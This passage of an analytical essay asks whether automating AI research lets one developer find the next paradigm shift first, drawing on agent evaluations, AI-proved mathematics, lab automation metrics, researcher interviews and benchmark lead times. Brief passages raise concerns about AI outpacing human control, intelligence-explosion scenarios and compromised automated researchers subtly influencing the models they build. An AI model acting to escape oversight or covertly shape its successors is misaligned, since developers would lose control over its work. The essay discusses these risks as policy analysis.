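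Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, rented GPUs and access to the web. It did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing crashed machines and producing a complete paper. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the project's collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

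The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with, and both reviewers found them reasonable. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and never returned to them. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining 100 or so arguing that no good detector existed. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so the hasty tests eliminated the best ideas early.

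The two agents' own review system never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, a developer could train a better AI researcher by using the AI's judgments as the reward in reinforcement learning. But the experiment can't show that the AI judges well, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have got the same two papers right.

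Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the project's leaders were also known, as they acknowledge, for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The researchers repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so neither the model nor the software seems to be the whole explanation. Stronger models have appeared since and might do better.

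Kirgis and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its ability to do frontier AI research. If Anthropic's own staff have a version without that limit, competitors can't pay to use the company's best research tool, and outsiders can't measure how good it is.

### Whether the best model solves what others cannot

The leading developer is most likely to discover a paradigm shift first when only the strongest AI can find it. Mathematics allows a fairly clean test of whether such capability thresholds exist, because models from different developers can attempt the same unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, chose them as both important and hard. Five models had one attempt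 at each problem, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Two of those four were earlier OpenAI models and two came from Anthropic, so the test included only one rival company. A score of two against zero could easily be luck. If a model had a 2 in 68 chance on every problem, it would fail at all of them 13% of the time. But Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and found that its successes were repeatable:

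| Erdős problem | Astra's successes | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so a model of equal ability would almost certainly have solved them too. The last three rows show that the threshold depends partly on money, since Astra solved those problems only with more than $300. The other models were not retried with more money. They may also have found proofs but failed to write them in Lean. One earlier AI disproof of an Erdős conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

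Other evidence suggests that a weaker model can sometimes reach the same result once someone gives it the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results by Astra, including the existence of non-sofic groups, a long-standing question in algebra. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Ryan Fedasiuk notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable then proved that non-sofic groups exist in ordinary chat sessions. Mowshowitz thinks the obstacle is often just that nobody has asked a model the right question. In such cases, the leader's announcement gives rivals most of what they need to reproduce the result.

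The leader's models also draw on other people's unfinished work. Experts told Scientific American that two of Astra's most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. But OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result for the problems in at least a decade. A leader in AI research could use public but unproven ideas in the same way.

Astra didn't lead for long. On 28 August, before Astra's release, OpenAI began training another internal model. By 21 September, that model had solved more than 100 open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's October release of proofs. So for several weeks, OpenAI's staff had a model that was much better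 at mathematics than the one its customers could use.

### OpenAI's manuscripts and the proofs that followed

The October release consisted of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the success rate was about 9%. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

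Checking the manuscripts takes much longer. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean code will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

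Even with a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge later found that the Lean code did not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

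Two results from the autumn have passed stronger checks. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

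Both proofs completed work that people had begun. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except its complexity. He says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the second part of the official problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

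Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that one step didn't carry over, that he replaced it with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the new proof largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people had built (72news.ru, 2026, relaying the Financial Times).

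These cases suggest that AI can supply the labour needed to finish a promising line of work. Continual learning is one such line in AI research. If it mainly needs ten more researchers like Balaban, the developer with the most automated researchers is well placed to finish it.

Mathematical breakthroughs have come from more than one company. Anthropic's model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, OpenAI's produced the Yang–Mills result, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) also mentions advances at Google. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster published results on fluid equations on the same day that OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. This may be another discovery made by more than one group, although Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

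### From proofs to new kinds of AI

A mathematical problem specifies exactly what to prove, and a computer can check the answer with little compute. That made it practical for OpenAI to try 4,000 problems and keep the few hundred successes. At three hours each, the attempts would take 12,000 hours of thinking, which a large data centre can complete quickly. Testing 4,000 new ways to train a model would be far more expensive. If each test needed $1 million of compute, the total would be $4 billion, and small tests would still miss methods that help only at scale.

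Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so a false result can look convincing to everybody. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this in safety research, where they expect automated work to contain systematic errors that both people and AI agents overlook. A developer looking for a new paradigm could similarly spend months scaling up the wrong method, and the error would be harder to notice if thousands of agents shared the same mistaken belief.

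AI research is easier than mathematics in one way, because a developer can use a training method without knowing why it works, while mathematicians complain that nobody understands some of the new proofs. Some shifts also show up quickly on a test with clear answers. DeepSeek could see its R1-Zero model improve at competition mathematics during training, so an automated search over reward schemes might have found that training method. The methods that succeeded in mathematics could find shifts like this, which would favour the developer that could run the most attempts. A new architecture whose advantage appears only in large models is much harder to find.

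Mathematicians have also already agreed that the problems are important. The shadow evaluations gave agents a clear question but no agreed test of a good answer, and the agents did badly. Nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of the models that produced the autumn's proofs, so the gap between mathematics and open-ended AI research may be smaller than the two sets of results suggest.

### How alike the ideas are

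Running many copies of one model helps less if they all produce the same ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 ideas on a research topic and found that only about 200 were distinct. Expert reviewers still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out an assigned idea from either the AI or a human. Ratings then fell much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, and the AI's advantage disappeared. Both studies used a model from 2024, so the exact numbers are out of date.

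Newer models also converge on similar methods. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of their agents' methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those against power-seeking used preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The agents could read one another's results, which encourages imitation, but Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence mainly to the published research on each fault. Performance kept improving while the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed slightly, as one would expect when the task is to refine a method that already works.

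A developer can push its agents to be more original. Chen and colleagues ran two further agents that could test a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, well above the human ideas' 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate behavioural test, the new power-seeking method did much better than the earlier one, while the new sycophancy method did worse. These are single runs with an AI judge, but they suggest that instructions can remove some of the sameness in agents' ideas.

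Scientists who use AI may also converge on the same topics. A study of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues, published in Nature in January 2026, found a narrower range of topics among AI users and 22% less engagement between scientists' follow-up work. The scientists chose their own topics, and may have favoured those with plentiful data because AI tools work best there. A laboratory's staff could similarly drift towards questions that their automated researchers handle well.

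If published research causes the convergence, rivals' agents will tend to share the leader's blind spots, since every developer's models learn from the same papers. The experiments offer little direct evidence on this. In the shadow evaluations, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared most of their weaknesses on the same question, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. A developer might avoid the shared blind spots by training its agents on its private results and failures, if those point in a different direction from the literature.

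### Wolf's objection

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks present models lack the main ability a paradigm shift requires. In *The Einstein AI model* he recalls that he was an excellent student but a mediocre researcher, because he could answer any question his teachers set but found it hard to doubt what they had taught him. He believes developers are training AI to be the same kind of student. The usual tests reward right answers to questions that people have already answered. Breakthroughs come from asking a question that nobody thought to ask or that seemed foolish, as when Copernicus contradicted almost everything that would have been in his training data.

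The mathematical proofs of 2026 are consistent with Wolf's argument. He predicted that AI would soon produce a formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said it would not count as a paradigm shift. He made the same point about move 37, the famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, because it was still a good answer to a question set by the rules of Go. Inventing a game as good as Go would be closer to what he means by a paradigm shift. The shadow evaluations also support his argument, because when the agents got disappointing results, they scaled back their claims but kept the premise.

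The best reply to Wolf is that his standard is higher than the one that matters for competition between AI developers. The shift to reasoning models combined two well-known ideas, reinforcement learning and chains of thought, and didn't need a thinker like Copernicus. Many people could have proposed the combination, but the compute to test it and the conviction to continue were scarce. Automated researchers that combine known methods and test them in large numbers might find the next shift of this kind even if they remain the obedient students Wolf describes.

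Some evidence also suggests that models can contradict accepted beliefs when they can check their work objectively. In October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a limit on the speed of algorithms that researchers had long assumed to be true. It released the model's output for experts to examine. Some of the 722 manuscripts answer questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, models are beginning to be able to ask new questions, at least in a field where a computer can settle the answer.

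Wolf proposes a test that could narrow the disagreement: take a recent discovery that a model can't have read about and see whether the model starts asking the right questions. The shadow evaluations are close to this, except that the human authors supplied the question. A version for paradigm shifts could train a model only on text from before the transformer or before o1, give it a realistic research budget, and record whether it proposed the new method and recognised its value. Recording recognition is important because Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reasonable ideas at the start but discarded them.

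## What laboratories report and researchers expect

Outsiders who test automated researchers must use publicly available models. A leading developer has newer models and can run thousands of copies on its own research problems. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published measurements of how their models are used in their own research. The results are relevant to whether one developer is far ahead in automating research, and whether AI has begun to choose what to investigate, which is the first step in searching for a paradigm shift.

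### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's September 2026 index of research automation uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

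To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in what Claude can do. A kind of work that rose from just below AL4 in February to just above it in August adds its full weight to the figure, however small the improvement. The index is also a poor measure of rare but important work. If each of the 378 finest categories counted equally, choosing a new research direction would make up about 0.25% of the total.

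OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. This is equivalent to each researcher having one agent running around the clock. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than people's total working time.

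Running time doesn't show how much the agents achieved. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and found that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, though he and OpenAI may be referring to different sets of tasks. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably common in open-ended research.

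### Why the figures don't rank the companies

Anthropic's 26% is a share of its work, while OpenAI's 3.1 is a ratio of running times, so comparing them can't establish which company is ahead. OpenAI also reports a hundredfold rise in the share of its research compute used for AI coding, which is just as hard to compare across laboratories because the rise could be from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.5% to 50%.

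Shares of AI-written code are similarly hard to compare. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note in their October 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, that several leading laboratories attribute most of their new code to AI. But one company may count every line that a programmer accepted from an autocomplete tool, while another counts only what an agent wrote by itself. These shares also leave out the parts of research that aren't coding.

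Even counts of agents are hard to compare. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If they ran around the clock, they would put in 90,000 eight-hour workdays a day. To match OpenAI's ratio of 3.1, Anthropic would need about 29,000 researchers, far more than it has. Anthropic may use many more agents per person, or it may count agents that are waiting for an experiment to finish. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries a risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

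The gap between these companies and everybody else is clearer. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per person. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that such budgets, together with early access to new models, could increase a laboratory's research advantage. Few university groups could spend as much. The hundred small groups may therefore lose ground to all the large developers in the discovery race, even if automation doesn't change the order among the large ones.

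### How much faster Anthropic has become

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the unpublished version the company gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.

METR read that version as part of the most detailed outside study of a laboratory so far. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main benchmark result as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5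 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the total speed-up is twofold, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.7 or 1.8 times, so METR's central estimate is consistent with Anthropic's public statement that AI alone had not yet doubled its pace.

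The figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two explanations from METR. Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A third possibility is that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. That would be direct evidence of a growing advantage, but the published numbers aren't enough to distinguish it from the other two explanations.

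The difference would have a moderate effect on the discovery race. Each of five equal developers has a 20% chance of finding the next paradigm shift first. If one searches 1.7 times as fast as the other four, its chance rises to about 30%, but each developer's chance stays at 20% if all five have sped up equally. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and the search for new paradigms may have sped up less.

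#### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that revealing what drives the speed-up would risk giving others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

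If McCandlish is right, Anthropic knows ways of automating research that at least some rivals don't. These methods would be valuable discoveries with their own exclusivity period, and they would help Anthropic make others. But Anthropic can't know everything its rivals already do, and it has commercial reasons to withhold its methods even if rivals already use them.

#### From productive staff to faster progress

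Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice the figure staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because respondents put little effort into their answers.

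Researchers also disagree about how much faster a laboratory moves when its staff get more done. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, the company estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a gain of about fortyfold. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that speeding up the staff's work fivefold would be enough.

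Suppose the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of staff output. A developer with ten times a rival's staff output and the same compute would then progress about 1.5 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 2.7 times as fast on Redwood's. Anthropic's estimate gives the same modest advantage as Aschenbrenner's, while Redwood's makes superior research automation considerably more valuable.

### Who chooses the direction

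People still choose the direction of research at both companies. To reach AL5 on Anthropic's index, Claude would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. OpenAI writes that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas to pursue. It sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

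This share probably understates the agents' influence on planning, since OpenAI measured it by the amount of text. A decision to try a new architecture fits into a sentence, while the code to test it may run to thousands of lines. But other accounts agree with the general picture. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Sarma and colleagues write that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, though companies don't disclose everything they run.

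Anthropic did find signs that its models' research taste is improving. It compared the next step that a model proposed in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's proposal was better than the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. These are small choices within projects that people had started. In the shadow evaluations, agents gave up reasonable ideas after a few hasty tests, so a model that proposes better next steps may still not show good judgement over a week. Still, Anthropic's results make it unlikely that research taste is a fixed limit. If it improves with each generation of models, the developer with the newest model will benefit first.

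The best evidence would be a record of where each laboratory's improvements came from. Sarma and colleagues found that no one, including the laboratories and the leading chip vendors, systematically reports how much of the gains came from AI-generated ideas. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a similar figure, the share of technical advances that AI produces. To calculate such a figure, companies would need to weight each advance by its value.

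### What 25 researchers expected

The companies' figures describe work already under way. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what they expect next. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered what automated research would look like, whether companies would release the systems that did it, and what risks and rules might follow.

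The sample limits what the counts can show, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the number who held each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through recommendations or professional contacts. The interviews also took place before most of the models discussed here existed, and the interviewers did not ask which developer would find the next paradigm shift.

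#### The split between companies and universities

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected fundamental obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. One explanation is that company staff see more of the evidence. A participant who had left such a company said that people inside had watched many sceptical arguments turn out to be false. It probably also matters that believers tend to join these companies, and that the companies need to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that colleagues might treat anybody who raised the subject as a crackpot.

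The disagreement affects whether today's leader in research automation is likely to stay ahead, though the interviews don't cover this. If the academics are right, full research automation itself requires a paradigm shift, and people will have to do much of the work of finding it. Today's leader would have only a limited advantage in that search, and whoever made the discovery could become the new leader in automation. If the company researchers are right, today's leader can reach full automation by refining current methods, then begin the search for later paradigm shifts with the best automated researchers.

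#### Having ideas and judging them

Fifteen participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be hard. A PhD student doubted that the models of the time could produce a paradigm-shifting idea, partly because often nobody can recognise one in advance. The student also said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

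The same student said it would be a real contribution if an AI system proposed the next paradigm for post-training and showed that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. The student expected milestones like this within one or two years. Such a test needs a lot of compute, so a developer with many chips would have an advantage even if good ideas were common.

Until AI can judge ideas well, a developer can have people do it. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* argues that people and AI working together would find paradigm shifts sooner than AI alone. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this for now, because many of its agents' longer tasks succeeded only after a person intervened. If the argument is right, the leading developer needs the best people as well as the best models. A rival with a slightly weaker model could find a paradigm shift first by hiring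 researchers who are better at judging ideas, and a researcher can change employers much more easily than a company can obtain its competitor's internal model.

Human judgement may stop being an advantage once agents produce results faster than people can assess them. A professor told Field and colleagues that the human would then "become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process. Companies would probably remove people from refinement first and leave the choice of new paradigms to them for longer.

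### Models kept for internal use

Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release AI that can meaningfully accelerate AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers. The paper's abstract reports a higher count, 17 of 25, perhaps because it includes some of the mixed answers.

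The most common reason participants gave for secrecy was that a released model would help competitors. They also pointed out that serving customers uses up chips the company needs for research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But companies need revenue and fresh investment, and a start-up founder thought this would force them to sell their best models. As a compromise, a company could keep its strongest model and sell cheaper ones distilled from it.

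Both predictions have partly come true, because companies now use their best models internally for weeks or months before selling them. People who follow only the public models will therefore tend to underestimate the leaders. OpenAI's spending on agents per researcher rose steeply from late July 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just received the model released to customers in September as GPT-6 Astra. METR learned of three unreleased models at Anthropic, one of which had finished training in July. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model because of data from new, unreleased models.

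A company may not be able to use its strongest model freely. In August, OpenAI moved work on Astra into more secure research environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Within a week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, and most of the freed compute went to other models. If the most capable systems are also the most dangerous to run, safety measures could reduce the leader's advantage.

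Six participants worried that automated research would concentrate power. One, who had left a leading company, feared that the first organisation to achieve it would permanently control the future of AI. The abstract lists power concentration among the most frequent concerns, but 17 transcripts contain the fear that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control it. Three participants doubted that a company could keep the advantage of being first, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries independently.

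Automated researchers may make secrets harder to keep. Sarma and colleagues warn that these systems have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the AI it helps to build. The same access would make an automated researcher an attractive target for a rival trying to steal a discovery.

### The scenarios at the CSET workshop

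The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, brought together experts from AI companies, government, academia and civil society in July 2025. Participants with strong views were split between those who expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and those who expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces this disagreement to different views of how research works and describes four of them, each with its own implications for the leading developer.

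- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research, and the boost grows from perhaps 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold. Progress soon removes any remaining bottleneck, including the search for new paradigms. Even a few months' lead could then mean a very large difference in capability.
- **Fizzle.** AI takes over the research in the same way, but the results are too small to sustain further gains, and capabilities level off. Rivals have time to catch up on the plateau, and the lead may depend on who finds the next paradigm shift.
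- **Amdahl's law.** AI speeds up some tasks, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising new research programmes. The slow tasks then set the pace, as they do at the end of a growth spurt, so even a large advantage in research automation helps the leader little.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI learns a task, people find that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Research may move very fast, but people remain essential, and a rival with better researchers keeps a chance.

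Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. People who expect rapid progress treat a weakness in current models as a temporary flaw in their tools. Sceptics argue that the tasks AI has mastered were unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

METR's estimate for Anthropic illustrates the problem. Research must double in pace before it can speed up tenfold, but its pace would also double if AI made 60% of the work six times as fast and left the rest unchanged. In that case, research could never exceed 2.5 times its original pace, however fast AI made that 60%. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months but isn't confident about this, and a bottleneck may not be visible until research reaches it.

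New evidence can still change forecasts. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, who contributed to the CSET report, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. They were surprised by the pace of research as a whole, though, which tells us little about AI's ability to find new paradigms.

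The CSET report arranges research tasks as a ladder, and that ability belongs near the top. The lower rungs are engineering and running experiments, and the upper ones are coming up with ideas and setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs, and they warn that data on the highest tasks may appear only shortly before AI automates research completely.

They suggest watching how a company divides its experiment compute between human-designed and AI-designed experiments. Because compute is scarce, a growing share for AI-designed experiments would be a good sign that the company trusts its models' research taste. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of that share either.

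## How quickly rivals catch up

A paradigm shift is worth most to its discoverer if rivals take a long time to get hold of it. Nobody records when one laboratory learns another's method, so the best available substitute is the time rivals take to match a leading model's scores. The most useful scale for this is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The Substack writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics behind it. In its usual form, the model is

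expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the capability needed to score 50% on a given benchmark, and a sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If D is 150 and a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 scores 50% and one with 160 scores about 73%. Epoch AI fits these values to all the known scores at once, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

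### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen more models reached the top between February 2024 and June 2026, and Epoch AI finds that they stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were 98 days for o1 and 96 days for o1-mini, two of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

The leading company changed less often than the leading model, because OpenAI often beat its own record. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the leading company changed nine times in the same period. Of the 831 days between Anthropic's first record in February 2024 and its latest in June 2026, OpenAI held the top place for 668 (80%), Anthropic for 124 and Google for 39.

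The same list shows how long each record stood before another company matched it.

| Record | First match by another company | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| o1 (December 2024) | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 216 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
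| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 days |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

For all 12 records from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median delay is about three and a half months. Individual delays can depend on tiny differences in score. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came within 0.2 points of o3 after 84 days, well inside the margin of error, but the delay in the table runs until Gemini 3 Pro.

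The record score rose by about 6 points a year before the shift to reasoning models. The release of o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points in a day, and it has risen by about 14 points a year since. DeepSeek matched o1-mini in just over four months, but by then OpenAI had released o1, and no other company took first place until the end of March 2025. OpenAI kept its lead for 200 days by improving on its discovery while others copied the first version. Its next lead, however, lasted 216 days without a comparable shift, so the discovery may not explain the length of the first.

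The leading companies have stayed close together. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an overall score of 166, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At a rate of 14 points a year, that lead amounts to about seven weeks of progress. On software-engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Writing and testing code makes up much of AI research, so the company with the highest overall score may not have had the best research tool.

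### Open-weight and Chinese models

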